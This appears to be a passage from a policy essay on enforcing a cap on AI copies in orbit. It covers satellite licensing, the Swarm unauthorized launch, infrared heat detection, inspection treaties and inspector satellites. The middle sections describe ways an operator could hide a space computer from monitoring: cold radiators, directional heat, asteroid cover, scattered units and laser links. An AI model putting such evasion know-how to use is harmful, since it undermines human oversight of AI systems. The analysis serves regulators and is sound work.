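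Since 2025 New Zealand has regulated ground stations that control satellites or receive their data, partly to keep out foreign operators who might threaten its security. The United States, by contrast, is making ground stations easier to license. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts New Satellite Licensing Reforms* (2025) describes rules under which a company can get a basic licence for a station without naming any satellite, and add satellites later by notifying the FCC. The agency would still receive a list of satellites, but often only after the company had chosen them.

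Laser links weaken this kind of control. Radio rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, and satellite lasers operate at frequencies dozens of times higher, so an operator can send any amount of data between satellites by laser without a radio licence. SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind would rely "almost entirely" on lasers. Sending the same 16-gigabyte model over a 100-gigabit laser link would take just over a second. The model could reach the satellite through Starlink, mixed in with the internet traffic of millions of households, and nobody could tell from a ground station's records where it went.

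In its comments, the Secure World Foundation listed governance and transparency among the issues for any system that relies nearly exclusively on lasers. The FCC may return to the subject, though it has no obvious authority over light. It plans to ask for comments on links between satellites in its next round of rules, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*.

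Laser links also give control to whoever owns the network that relays the data. Converge Digest reports that Starcloud will use Starlink's laser links for its own data centres, so SpaceX could disconnect a competitor's satellites, and an American court could order it to. This control would last only until another country offered a similar relay. Disconnecting a satellite also does not stop its computers. An operator that sold the minds' work would lose all its customers at once, but one that only wanted the minds to exist could leave them running until the hardware failed.

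## Satellites launched or operated without permission

Licences can control what goes into orbit only if companies comply when refused one. In January 2018, a month after the FCC refused to license its four satellites, the Californian start-up Swarm Technologies launched them anyway. The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018) describes this, on the best evidence available, as the first launch of a commercial satellite without authorisation. The satellites were far too small to run a digital mind, but an operator who wanted to exceed a cap on the number of digital minds could also try launching without a licence.

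### How Swarm reached orbit

Swarm Technologies planned to sell cheap data connections for sensors in remote places. In 2017 it asked the FCC for an experimental licence to test four satellites called SpaceBEEs. Each was 10 centimetres square and 2.8 centimetres thick, and together they weighed less than 1.3 kilograms. The company's *SWARM Orbital Debris Assessment Report* (2017) proposed a launch in September 2017.

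The FCC refused in December because it was worried about collisions. The US military's Space Surveillance Network could not reliably detect objects with any dimension under 10 centimetres. Swarm had fitted reflectors to make the satellites easier to detect by radar, but according to ARRL's *Launch of “SpaceBEEs” Unauthorized, FCC Tells California Technology Developer*, the FCC thought these would help only the small part of the network that uses a particular band of high frequencies. If a SpaceBEE came close to another satellite, that satellite's operator might not know whether to move it.

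The SpaceBEEs went up anyway on 12 January 2018, on an Indian PSLV rocket that carried about thirty satellites. The launch documents did not name the SpaceBEEs' owner, but *Four Cubesats Snuck into Orbit Without Regulatory Approval, FCC Says* explains that the description in those documents matched Swarm's application to the FCC, which named the same rocket. Anyone who compared the two could have identified the owner.

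The FCC learned of the launch only in March, according to In Compliance's *Company to Pay $900,000 for Unauthorized Satellite Launch*. On 7 March, almost eight weeks after the launch, the agency suspended a permission it had already given Swarm for other satellites. In *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, Serafini (2018) told Swarm that the agency needed to assess whether the company was still fit to hold a licence.

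### The settlement and what followed

The main official account is the FCC's December 2018 order, *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc*. Swarm admitted to the unauthorized launch of its SpaceBEE satellites only after the FCC had discovered it. Investigators then learned that the company had also tested radio equipment without permission, including links between weather balloons and ground stations. IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Asks FCC for Permission to Have Its Rogue Satellites Phone Home* had reported that summer that the satellites were orbiting without transmitting, but the order found that Swarm had operated them as well as launched them.

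Swarm admitted breaking the law, agreed to pay $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. For three years it also had to report to the FCC before each launch. Fortune (2018) reports that the agency's staff first proposed a penalty about half as large, and that Swarm cited advice from its lawyers. The commissioners rejected the lower figure. One of them, Michael O'Rielly, thought even $900,000 was probably too small to deter anyone and expected bad publicity to do more (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, 2018). The Communications Act also allows up to a year in prison for a wilful first offence, but nobody went to prison.

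The delay may have hurt Swarm more than the fine. Swarm lost a place on a Rocket Lab launch planned for April 2018, and in June it told the FCC that it "urgently" needed to show investors and customers that its network worked. In August the FCC (2018) let Swarm contact the four SpaceBEEs, but only to collect tracking data. In early December, before the settlement, a SpaceX rocket launched three more Swarm satellites, this time with permission.

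The settlement also ended the FCC's inquiry into whether Swarm was fit to hold licences. A day after the FCC announced the fine, Swarm applied to launch dozens more satellites, IEEE Spectrum reported. The FCC (2019) approved a constellation of 150 satellites despite objections from a rival, Orbcomm. The 15-year licence started in September 2020, according to the FCC (2020). SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021.

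Swarm Technologies' *Exhibit A* (2018) predicted that the original four satellites would stay in orbit for 4.5 to 4.9 years, so they should have burned up in the second half of 2022. The FCC could not have made Swarm bring them down early, because they had no engines.

### Why nobody stopped the launch

Swarm booked its launch with the Indian launch company through Spaceflight Industries, a Seattle broker that finds room on rockets for small satellites. Spaceflight's president, Curt Blake, told SpaceNews (2018) that getting approvals was the satellite developer's job. He had assumed that nobody would launch without them. Spaceflight did not know about the refusal, and Blake later said that Swarm had misrepresented its position.

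According to Business Standard (2018), the contract between Spaceflight and Antrix, the commercial arm of the Indian space agency, made the customer responsible for obtaining all permits. Antrix therefore relied on Spaceflight, and Spaceflight relied on Swarm, the only one of the three that knew about the FCC's decision.

The FCC relied on Swarm to obey because it had no role in approving Indian launches. The FAA's payload review did not apply either, because it covers launches the FAA licenses, and Swarm had only bought space on a foreign government's rocket.

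Nevertheless, India was a launching state and would have shared liability for any damage. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the United States may be responsible for what its nationals do in space even when it has not authorised it. But neither country routinely checked the other's decisions.

In April 2018 the FCC tried to get launch companies to keep unlicensed satellites off their rockets. It warned them that they might have to remove such satellites, which could delay the other customers on the launch. *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch* (Henry, 2018) reports that the FCC also told them to be careful with customers who sought another country's approval late in the preparations.

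Spaceflight introduced its own rule. Blake told a conference that the company would treat a missing licence as a warning about 30 days before launch, when engineers normally load a satellite into the device that releases it. He said Spaceflight would certainly not put an unlicensed satellite on the rocket, according to GeekWire (2018). Rocket Lab's chief executive also said his company would not launch satellites without the necessary approvals.

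These changes would make it harder to repeat what Swarm did but would do less to enforce a population cap. Operators commonly consider other countries' regulators early in a project, as the FCC acknowledged, so someone planning to break a cap could show the broker a genuine licence from a country that has no cap.

### Tracking did not fail

The FCC had feared that nobody could track the SpaceBEEs reliably. Swarm said in June 2018 that the military had tracked them without gaps. The company had an interest in saying so, but the satellites did have live entries in the military's public catalogue. The Space Review also quotes the head of LeoLabs, a company with its own radars, as saying it had been tracking them automatically "even before we knew they were special".

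Radar could locate the satellites but not reveal that the FCC had refused them a licence. The Space Review recommended better links between the agencies that track satellites and those that license them. A government with a cap could go further and compare each new object in the catalogue with a list of approved satellites. If the FCC had done this in 2018, it could have started asking questions within days.

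The case is therefore poor evidence that someone could hide a large computer in orbit. SpaceX's AI1 design is about 700 times as wide as a SpaceBEE. An operator might still launch a large computer without permission, but other governments would probably notice it soon afterwards and then have to decide what to do about a satellite already in orbit.

### What the United Nations register misses

A government could look up an unfamiliar satellite in the United Nations register, but the register lists only about 91% of the objects launched, according to a 2023 count by the UN space office. About 75 countries have joined the Registration Convention, many fewer than have joined the Outer Space Treaty, though countries that haven't joined can register satellites voluntarily.

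The convention also sets no deadline for entries. It requires a state to report "as soon as practicable", and governments often send their entries in batches, months after the launches. A satellite that breaks a cap could therefore run for months before its entry appeared, even if its state of registry complied with the convention.

Some satellites are missing from the United Nations register because countries disagree about who should register them. In 2003 the Netherlands told the United Nations that it was not the launching state of satellites that a Dutch company, New Skies, had taken over in orbit. It did not register them, though it accepted responsibility for their operation.

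In October 2019 the US Air Force's X-37B spaceplane landed after more than two years in orbit, and the Air Force revealed that it had released several small satellites during the flight. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps his own catalogue of launches, pointed out that the United States had not reported them to the United Nations. Radar operators also had no public entry for them until the following year.

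The register contains few details even about the secret satellites it includes. Russia typically describes its military satellites as carrying out assignments for its Ministry of Defence. The United States has used a standard phrase about "practical applications" such as weather or communications, which could cover almost anything.

### Penalties for breaking licence conditions

Licensed operators sometimes break the conditions of their licences. *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, a presentation by the FCC's satellite staff, describes two cases besides Swarm's. The FCC announced another in January 2026.

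| Company | Year settled | What it did | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | 2018 | Launched and operated four satellites without a licence | $900,000 |
| L3Harris | 2019 | Transmitted 324 times on frequencies outside its licence | $100,000 |
| DISH | 2023 | Left an old satellite in too low a disposal orbit | $150,000 |
| Marlink | 2026 | Broke security conditions attached to its licences | $175,000 |

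The defence company L3Harris made unauthorised transmissions from a briefcase-sized satellite over 13 days. The FCC penalised the company even though the transmissions caused no harmful interference. A regulator can therefore enforce a licence condition without proving that anyone was harmed. This would help it enforce a cap on running digital minds, since extra copies on a satellite might not harm anyone outside it.

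The DISH case shows the limits of a fine. The television company had promised to move its satellite EchoStar-7 at least 300 kilometres above geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation at an altitude of about 36,000 kilometres. It misjudged how much fuel was left, and the satellite rose only 122 kilometres above that orbit. DISH paid the fine, which equalled about five minutes of its 2022 revenue, admitted the breach and promised to track its fuel better. The FCC says that moving or refuelling the satellite is not currently practicable.

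The closest precedent for a condition about digital minds is the FCC's enforcement action against Marlink, a satellite communications provider. Marlink had made promises to Team Telecom, a group of federal agencies led by the Justice Department that reviews the security risks of foreign involvement in American telecommunications. The FCC enforced those promises even though they had nothing to do with interference or debris. A security agency could perhaps ask an operator for a similar promise to limit the number of running copies, at least when the operator had foreign owners.

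### The fine and the value of a satellite

Swarm's $900,000 fine was large for four satellites that together weighed about as much as a laptop, but it would matter much less to the owner of a computing satellite. It would add about 16% to the five-year cost of a rack in orbit, which is $5.8 million by Forethought's figures at a launch price of $250 per kilogram.

If the satellite ran 500 copies for those five years, the fine would be $360 per copy per year, on top of about $2,300 in other costs. An operator who expected each copy to earn $3,000 a year would still expect a profit. If minds needed less computation and the satellite could run 50,000 copies, the fine would be less than $4 per copy per year.

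The fine might not grow with the size of the fleet either. Swarm paid $900,000 for four satellites, or $225,000 each. If an operator paid the same sum for 100 computing satellites, the fine would be $9,000 each. These settlements were for radio and debris offences, though, and a legislature could set much higher penalties for breaking a cap. A fine of $10 a day for each extra copy would cost the owner of 500 extra copies about $1.8 million a year, but the government would have to know how many copies were running.

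The threat to refuse future licences could be a stronger deterrent. Swarm needed the FCC's approval for every satellite it hoped to launch, and SpaceX would risk a licence for a million satellites. A company that wanted only one satellite and had already launched it would have much less to lose.

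## Finding and measuring a distant computer

Radars easily tracked Swarm's four tiny satellites because the satellites were in low orbit. A computer near the Moon would be harder to follow, and beyond the Moon astronomers mostly find spacecraft by accident while searching for asteroids. But every computer gives off heat, which a sensitive enough telescope can detect from millions of kilometres away.

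### Tracking objects near the Earth

The US Space Force runs the largest tracking network, a mixture of radars and telescopes around the world. A radar sends radio pulses and picks up the echoes. Each pulse spreads out on the way to the satellite, and the echo spreads out on the way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. A satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, returns an echo about 18 million times weaker than the same satellite at 550 kilometres.

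Trackers rely mainly on telescopes for high orbits, because the reflected sunlight that telescopes detect dims only with the square of the distance. The network's catalogue includes objects as small as about 5 to 10 centimetres in low orbit and 30 centimetres to a metre in geostationary orbit. SpaceX's AI1 would be far larger than both limits.

Marcy (2026) estimates in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* that a 5-gigawatt orbital data centre with panels measuring 4 kilometres by 4 kilometres would outshine Venus. He scales up from Starlink satellites, which have about 105 square metres of panels and are just too faint to see without a telescope. By the same scaling, a single AI1, with roughly 1,000 square metres of panels, would be visible to the naked eye from a dark place. Marcy also warns that catalogues still lack many satellites and that unannounced manoeuvres are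 hard to detect. An operator could move a satellite after launch, and trackers would have to find it again.

### Coverage towards the Moon

A sphere that reaches the Moon has more than 700 times the volume of one that reaches geostationary orbit. Observers on the ground or in ordinary Earth orbits struggle to find and track objects in that space, according to *Embedded State Estimation for Optimization of Cislunar Space Domain Awareness Constellation Design* (2024). ("Cislunar" means between the Earth and the Moon.) The Moon's glare hides objects close to it in the sky. The Earth and the Moon both pull on anything between them, so a small error in an object's measured speed soon becomes a large error in its predicted position.

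Engineers have proposed telescopes on the Moon or in wide orbits through the region. *Optimizing Multi-Spacecraft Cislunar Space Domain Awareness Systems via Hidden-Genes Genetic Algorithm* (2023) notes that one spacecraft would not be enough to monitor it.

Telescopes that search for asteroids could still detect an AI1 at the Moon's distance, since they can see objects several times fainter. The difficulty would be knowing where to point them and then keeping track of the satellite.

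### Why a computer has to give off heat

An operator can make a satellite harder to find by radar or reflected light, for example by painting it black or giving it a shape that deflects radar pulses. Heat is harder to suppress, because it depends on how much power the computer uses. In *Slysh haloes*, an astronomer's study of how to find alien computers, Garrett (2026) writes that a computer's operator can choose not to emit radio signals but can't avoid emitting waste heat.

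According to Garrett, the only alternatives to giving off a computer's energy as heat are storing it and sending it away in a concentrated beam, such as a laser. Chemical storage holds at most about one electronvolt per atom. At that limit, storing the energy used by a one-megawatt computer would take about 2,000 tonnes of new material every year if its atoms were as light on average as those in water, and real batteries hold far less energy. A laser runs on electricity, and a computer's heat cannot all be turned back into electricity, so a laser could carry away only part of the energy.

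Most computers in space would give off several times more heat than their chips do. AI1's panels convert less than a fifth of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, and most of the rest warms the panels, so the whole satellite would give off roughly 1 megawatt of heat, although its computers use only 120 kilowatts. A nuclear reactor also loses most of its energy as waste heat.

### How bright a distant computer would be

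Suppose a computer gives off heat at a rate P, equally in all directions. By the time the heat has travelled a distance d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The flux F, or power that reaches each square metre of a telescope, is therefore:

F = P/(4πd²)

A computer that gives off 1 megawatt produces a flux of 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts per square metre at a distance of one astronomical unit (the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres).

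A telescope measures only part of this, because it looks at a limited range of wavelengths. Astronomers use the flux density S, the flux per unit of frequency. For an ideal radiator at temperature T, it is:

S = F × πB/(σT⁴), where B = (2hν³/c²)/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

B is the brightness of the radiator at frequency ν, h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and k is Boltzmann's constant. σT⁴ is the total heat radiated per square metre, given by the Stefan-Boltzmann law. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) and a wavelength of 12 micrometres, πB/(σT⁴) is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hertz. Multiplying this by F gives about 10⁻³¹ watts per square metre per hertz.

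Astronomers measure such faint sources in microjanskys. One microjansky is 10⁻³² of those units, so the computer's flux density is about 10 microjanskys. A computer that gave off 1 gigawatt would be a thousand times brighter, at about 10,000 microjanskys.

### What telescopes could find

NASA mapped the whole sky in infrared with its WISE telescope in 2010 and switched the telescope off in 2024. Its successor, NEO Surveyor, will look for asteroids that could hit the Earth. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-year survey that would start after a launch in September 2027. The James Webb Space Telescope is much more sensitive but examines one tiny patch of sky at a time.

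The table below shows how much heat a 300-kelvin computer one astronomical unit away would have to give off for each telescope to detect it. The Webb limit comes from *The Mid-Infrared Instrument for the James Webb Space Telescope, IX* (Glasse, Rieke and colleagues, 2015) and assumes an observation of almost three hours.

| Telescope | Wavelength (micrometres) | Faintest source (microjanskys) | Heat needed |
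|---|---|---|---|
| WISE, survey | 12 | About 1,000 | About 100 MW |
| NEO Surveyor, survey | 6–10 | 110–280 | 23–59 MW |
| NEO Surveyor, aimed at a target | 6–10 | 25–63 | 5–13 MW |
| Webb, aimed at a target | 12.8 | About 1 | 0.1 MW |

Neither survey could find the 1-megawatt computer at this distance. NEO Surveyor would detect it only within about 20 to 30 million kilometres, so it would miss a satellite like AI1 in orbit around the Sun for most of the satellite's life. Webb could detect the computer, whose signal would be ten times the telescope's detection limit, but astronomers would need to know where to look.

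Webb would be impractical as a search tool. *JWST MIRI Flight Performance* (Dicken, García Marín and colleagues, 2024) gives the field of view of Webb's MIRI camera as 74 by 113 arcseconds, so covering the whole sky would take about 64 million images and, at almost three hours each, 20,000 years. Webb does sometimes find objects by chance. *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources* (2025) reports that astronomers found previously unknown asteroids in images of a distant star by shifting and adding the images along many possible paths.

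Adding images together works better when astronomers already know an object's path. *NEOWISE* (2015) describes how astronomers did this for four small moons of Jupiter and Saturn, using WISE images, and detected heat that did not show up in single images. Clues to a computer's path could come from its launch, an intercepted radio signal or an informant. A government that kept good records of what left Earth could therefore detect much smaller computers than one that had to search the sky.

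### Finding a computer and recognising it

The 1-gigawatt computer would be bright enough for either survey to detect, but astronomers might take it for an asteroid. An asteroid about a kilometre wide near the Earth's orbit gives off the same power. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the world's list of asteroids, announced the Tesla car that SpaceX had launched in 2018 as a new asteroid, then withdrew the announcement a day later.

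A 20-megawatt computer would look like an asteroid about 140 metres wide. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023) estimates that the NEO Surveyor telescope alone would find about 66% of near-Earth asteroids larger than this in five years. A computer of that size in a similar orbit would have at least a one-in-three chance of being missed. If it ran on solar power with chips like AI1's, it could run up to 15,000 copies that each needed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, more than the imaginary country's cap of 10,000.

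NEO Surveyor would also miss anything near the Earth or the Moon. It will sit about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth in the direction of the Sun, and it can't point more than 125 degrees away from the Sun. The Earth and the Moon will always be out of view because, from the telescope's position, they are almost directly opposite the Sun.

### Hiding with a colder radiator

An operator could try to hide the heat by spreading it over a larger, colder radiator. Garrett argues that this makes a computer larger but no fainter, since it must still radiate the same total power. To radiate 1 megawatt, a two-sided radiator needs about 1,100 square metres at 300 kelvin and 1.4 square kilometres at 50 kelvin.

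The wavelength changes, though, and that matters more to an operator today than Garrett's argument suggests, because a cold radiator would currently hide a computer well. At 50 kelvin, a radiator emits most of its heat at around 100 micrometres and almost none at 12. At 100 micrometres, the 1-megawatt computer would reach about 75 microjanskys from one astronomical unit away. Europe's Herschel telescope, which stopped working in 2013, had typical errors of 1,200 to 1,500 microjanskys in its surveys of nearby stars. Garrett notes that astronomers have had no comparable coverage since then, though they have proposed a successor called PRIMA.

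A computer that uses a large radiator to hide its heat would be hard to build near the Earth. A radiator of 1.4 square kilometres that faced the Sun would intercept almost 2 gigawatts of sunlight, about 2,000 times the heat it was meant to hide. The operator would need a sunshade or would have to keep the radiator edge-on to the Sun. The computer would also need a reactor, because solar panels have to face the Sun and their warmth would reveal it.

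Objects far from the Sun stay cold without refrigeration. Garrett calculates that one 550 astronomical units away would settle at about 12 kelvin. By his formula, a computer there using a terawatt would have a brightness of about 600 microjanskys at submillimetre wavelengths, which lie between infrared and radio. A typical survey can only detect sources brighter than about 2,000 microjanskys. With AI1's chips, the computer could run up to four billion copies, but it would need about 2 billion tonnes of thin film to collect sunlight and shed heat, which is too much to launch from the Earth.

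### Pointing the heat away from the Earth

NEO Surveyor and Webb both stay within about 2 million kilometres of the Earth. From Jupiter, they would appear in almost the same direction, so an operator there could hide a computer from both by radiating its heat only towards the opposite half of the sky.

Sending waste heat in only some directions would at first require a modest increase in radiator area. A radiator with one insulated side needs twice the area of a two-sided one. A narrower beam needs more, because mirrors can concentrate heat radiation into a smaller angle only if the opening gets bigger. A cone extending 30 degrees either side of its centre needs four times the area of a one-sided radiator, and one extending 10 degrees needs about 33 times.

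Solar power also makes the computer harder to hide. From Jupiter, the Earth is never more than about 11 degrees from the Sun, so panels that face the Sun also face the Earth. The operator could coat the front of the panels with a material that absorbs sunlight but emits little infrared, which would send most of the heat out of the back. Garrett accepts that surfaces designed to emit little at particular wavelengths could defeat some of his tests. Governments could respond by placing telescopes in other parts of the Solar System, so the operator would have to hide from several directions at once.

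### Using an asteroid as cover

An asteroid's own heat could hide the heat of a computer on it. A kilometre-wide asteroid near the Earth's orbit absorbs about a gigawatt of sunlight and emits it as heat. A 1-megawatt computer on its surface would add 0.1% to that heat. A 100-megawatt reactor and its computers would add 10%. Astronomers often work out an asteroid's size from its heat, so they might conclude that the asteroid was 5% wider than it is. That reactor might supply 30 megawatts of electricity, enough for about 125,000 copies.

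The disguise would work less well farther out, where asteroids receive less sunlight. In the asteroid belt, at 2.5 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the same asteroid would give off only about 170 megawatts, and astronomers would easily notice an extra 100 megawatts if they had measured the asteroid before.

An operator could also bury the computer in an asteroid. One a kilometre wide could absorb a megawatt of heat for about 25 years and warm by only 1 °C on average. Garrett's argument about storage does not apply here, because it concerns civilisations that use the power of a whole star. Rock conducts heat badly, so the operator would have to lay pipes through much of the asteroid to spread the heat. The operator would also still need a source of power.

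### Splitting the computer into small units

A thousand 1-megawatt computers would give off as much heat as a single gigawatt computer. But if they were scattered across the Solar System, a telescope would have to detect each one separately, and each would be too faint for NEO Surveyor to detect at one astronomical unit. Splitting the computer this way would reduce performance only slightly if each mind fit on one satellite.

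Hiding every unit would be hard. If the thousand computers were spread evenly around the Earth's orbit, about 40 to 65 of them at any time would be close enough for NEO Surveyor to detect. Finding a few might alert a government to the rest. An operator could avoid this by choosing orbits that never came near the Earth, but the journey would be longer and the radio links weaker.

### Waste heat around other stars

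At the distance of another star, splitting a computer into a swarm would not help at all, because the swarm would merge into a single point of light. Garrett shows that the swarm's flux density would depend only on its total power, temperature and distance. Astronomers have used this to look for Dyson spheres, hypothetical swarms of structures that aliens might build to collect much of a star's light. Such a swarm would look like a star that gives off more infrared light than expected.

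A Swedish-led project, Hephaistos, searched about 5 million stars for extra heat of this kind, using data from WISE and other telescopes. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, all small, cool stars. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed two of them with Webb. In both cases the extra heat came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from the star in the sky. WISE could not separate the two because, at 12 micrometres, its images blur together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart. Chance alignments with dusty galaxies could explain all seven candidates, according to an estimate cited in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026).

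These searches could detect only enormous amounts of power. The candidates appeared to give off 7 to 17% of their total light as infrared. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) finds that an alien project giving off 10¹⁸ watts, about 50,000 times what humanity uses, would be several orders of magnitude too faint for WISE to detect at about 3,000 light-years.

Garrett thinks existing observations of nearby stars could reveal cold computers that use about 10²⁰ watts, but nobody has yet analysed the data to look for them. With chips like AI1's, that power could run about 400 quadrillion copies. A government that tried to enforce a cap around another star by measuring heat could therefore miss 50 million times as many copies as there are people on Earth.

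### What heat can and cannot measure

Astronomers could work out a computer's temperature by measuring its heat at several wavelengths. If they also knew its distance, they could work out its total power, which limits how much computing it can do. If the 1-gigawatt computer put all its power into chips like AI1's, it could run about 4 million copies, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If it used solar panels like AI1's, the figure would fall to under 800,000. With those panels and 10¹⁸ calculations a second per copy, it would be under 800.

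Better chips would raise these limits, up to a final limit set by physics. This is the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer can release when it erases one bit of information. At 300 kelvin it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, a gigawatt could in theory run about 350 billion copies at 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The Landauer limit falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer at 10 kelvin could do 30 times as much with the same power. Computers that avoided erasing bits could in principle do even better. A government that wanted a useful estimate would have to know what chips the operator had.

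Heat measured from far away would not even show whether the computer was switched on. Solar panels absorb about the same amount of sunlight whether or not the chips are running, and any electricity the chips don't use stays in the panels as heat. The radiator would be colder when the chips were idle, but from one astronomical unit away, Webb could not distinguish it from the panels if they were less than about 300 kilometres apart. Only a nearby spacecraft could compare the two.

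Even if astronomers knew that the chips were running, they could not determine from the heat whether the programs were minds, how many copies there were or who owned the computer. They might trace its orbit back to a particular launch, which would identify who launched the hardware but not who uploaded the minds.

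## Inspecting a computer in space

Telescopes can measure a computer's heat from far away, but they can't show which programs it is running. To learn more, a government could send a spacecraft to photograph the computer, examine it before launch, or run an inspection program on the machine itself. Treaties give governments a right to visit each other's bases on the Moon but not to inspect satellites in orbit, where companies plan to put most of their space data centres.

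### What the treaties allow

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets each party visit the bases, vehicles and equipment that other parties keep on the Moon or any other celestial body. Visitors must give reasonable notice so that the two sides can consult and take precautions against accidents and disruption. The right would cover a data centre on the Moon or buried in an asteroid. No government is known to have used this right.

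Article XII would be a weak way to enforce a cap. It grants access "on a basis of reciprocity", which suggests that a country that turns visitors away cannot insist on visiting others. It is unclear what a country with no base on the Moon could offer in return. The article also covers access to the building but does not mention the data, so an inspector could look at every rack in a lunar data centre without learning what any of them was running. An operator with a week's notice could also pause the extra copies, store them as files and restart them after the visitors left.

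Article X concerns observation from a distance. A state must consider, on equal terms, other parties' requests to observe the flight of the objects it launches, and the states involved agree on the conditions. This might help a government set up a tracking station in another country, but the article gives nobody a right to approach or open a satellite.

The Moon Agreement gives its parties broader inspection rights. Under Article 15, each party may check that the others are complying, whether alone, with another state's help or through the United Nations. The agreement requires notice but includes no reciprocity condition. It defines the Moon to include orbits around it, so the right to visit arguably covers satellites in those orbits. But it does not bind any of the countries that have landed on the Moon.

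The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 gives inspectors the most freedom. Each country with a vote under the treaty may appoint observers, who have "complete freedom of access at any time", without giving notice, to every part of Antarctica, including stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. Governments have carried out dozens of these inspections since the 1960s. They look mainly for military activity and damage to the environment, which inspectors can often see by walking around. A treaty capping the number of digital minds could copy the right of access, but its inspectors would also need permission to read a computer's files.

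None of these provisions lets a state inspect a satellite orbiting the Earth, and boarding one would require the consent of its state of registry. But no treaty sets a minimum distance between satellites. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states only to pay due regard to each other's interests and to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference. A state can therefore send a spacecraft to photograph a foreign satellite up close, and several states do.

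### Satellites that watch other satellites

An inspector satellite is a spacecraft that approaches another to observe it at close range. The United States has launched pairs of them since 2014 under the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). They drift slightly above and below geostationary orbit and pass close to the satellites there. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024) reports that they have made hundreds of manoeuvres and approached more than a dozen working satellites, according to a Russian-run tracking network. A Chinese study covered by SpaceNews found 14 approaches to Chinese satellites in 2020 and 2021, the closest of which came within 9.54 kilometres of Shijian-20.

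The cameras' specifications are secret, but a telescope with a 20-centimetre mirror could in principle show details about 3 centimetres across from 10 kilometres away. That would be enough to count a satellite's antennas and measure its solar panels. Air University's *China Can Track GSSAP* (2024) reports that Chinese engineers used the Russian-led network's records of GSSAP's approaches to simulate what it could photograph from that distance. A country can therefore often tell when somebody is inspecting its satellites.

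The United States has said more about inspections of friendly satellites. In 2016 the US Navy's communications satellite MUOS-5 failed to reach its planned orbit, and GSSAP satellites photographed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Command Responds to Navy SOS* explains that GSSAP can show an object's location, orbit and size, which can help analysts work out what went wrong. In 2019 the Air Force sent another inspector, Mycroft, to check the solar panels of an American satellite that had stopped communicating. More recently, an American satellite approached a British one and passed its observations to Britain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program*. Countries that had agreed on a cap could invite similar inspections.

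Russia's two Luch spacecraft, launched in 2014 and 2023, stay near their targets for much longer. RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026) says they have often followed the same satellite for months, sometimes within 5 kilometres, to intercept its radio signals to and from the ground. The newer one has approached at least 17 European satellites, according to Kyiv Post's *Russian Spacecraft Suspected of Intercepting, Shadowing European Satellites*. Semafor's *Russia suspected of intercepting EU satellites* (2026) reports that the European satellites lack computers advanced enough to encrypt their transmissions. The head of Germany's space command thinks Luch has probably recorded the commands that operators send to their satellites, and RAND warns that such recordings could help Russia imitate the commands. The Secure World Foundation suspects three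 American satellites of similar eavesdropping.

A government could learn more about whether an operator was obeying a cap from intercepted signals than from photographs. If the operator sold the work of digital minds over an unencrypted radio link from a satellite, a nearby inspector could read what the minds wrote and estimate how many customers they served. But an operator breaking the law would have a strong reason to encrypt the link. Starmind will also rely almost entirely on lasers, whose beams are so narrow that an inspector would have to fly into one to pick up the signal.

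Astroscale, a Japanese company, got much closer to its target in 2024, with the owner's permission. Japan's space agency, JAXA, had hired it to examine the upper stage of a Japanese rocket that had been in orbit since 2009. The inspector, ADRAS-J, weighed about 150 kilograms, and the stage was about 600 kilometres up, according to a presentation by Iwamoto. ADRAS-J launched in February and was within several hundred metres of the stage two months later. In July it circled the stage at a distance of about 50 metres and photographed it from all sides. In November it came within 15 metres, but its collision-avoidance system detected an unexpected change in how the two objects were aligned and moved it away (Astroscale, 2024).

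The pictures showed no major damage to the fitting that a later spacecraft is meant to grip. JAXA's *CRD2 Phase I / ADRAS-J Update* (2024) also describes string-like objects on the sides of the stage, which are probably protective tape. The pictures were valuable to JAXA because it needed to know the condition of the outside. A government that photographed an AI1 satellite from 50 metres would see its panels and radiator clearly, but not its chips.

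Inspections can also cause damage. In 2005 an American spacecraft called DART accidentally bumped into the satellite it was approaching. A government that hit a foreign satellite during an inspection could be liable for the damage, even if the satellite was violating a cap.

Fuel limits how many satellites an inspector can visit. GSSAP's operators have to plan a route months in advance because the satellites cannot refuel, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Explains Limits Of GSSAP Surveillance Satellites*. Geostationary satellites are easier to visit because they all follow nearly the same path, whereas satellites in low orbit circle the Earth at many different angles. Tilting an orbit by 10 degrees at an altitude of 550 kilometres requires a velocity change of about 1.3 kilometres a second, and an ordinary chemical engine would burn at least a third of the spacecraft's starting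 weight to achieve it.

Starmind's dawn-dusk satellites would be easier to visit one after another because their orbits would be tilted at similar angles. But a single inspector that reached one satellite a day would still need about 2,700 years to visit a million. Governments without their own inspectors could buy photographs. HEO, an Australian company, recently flew past a classified Chinese satellite to study its features, according to RAND.

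### The PAXSAT study

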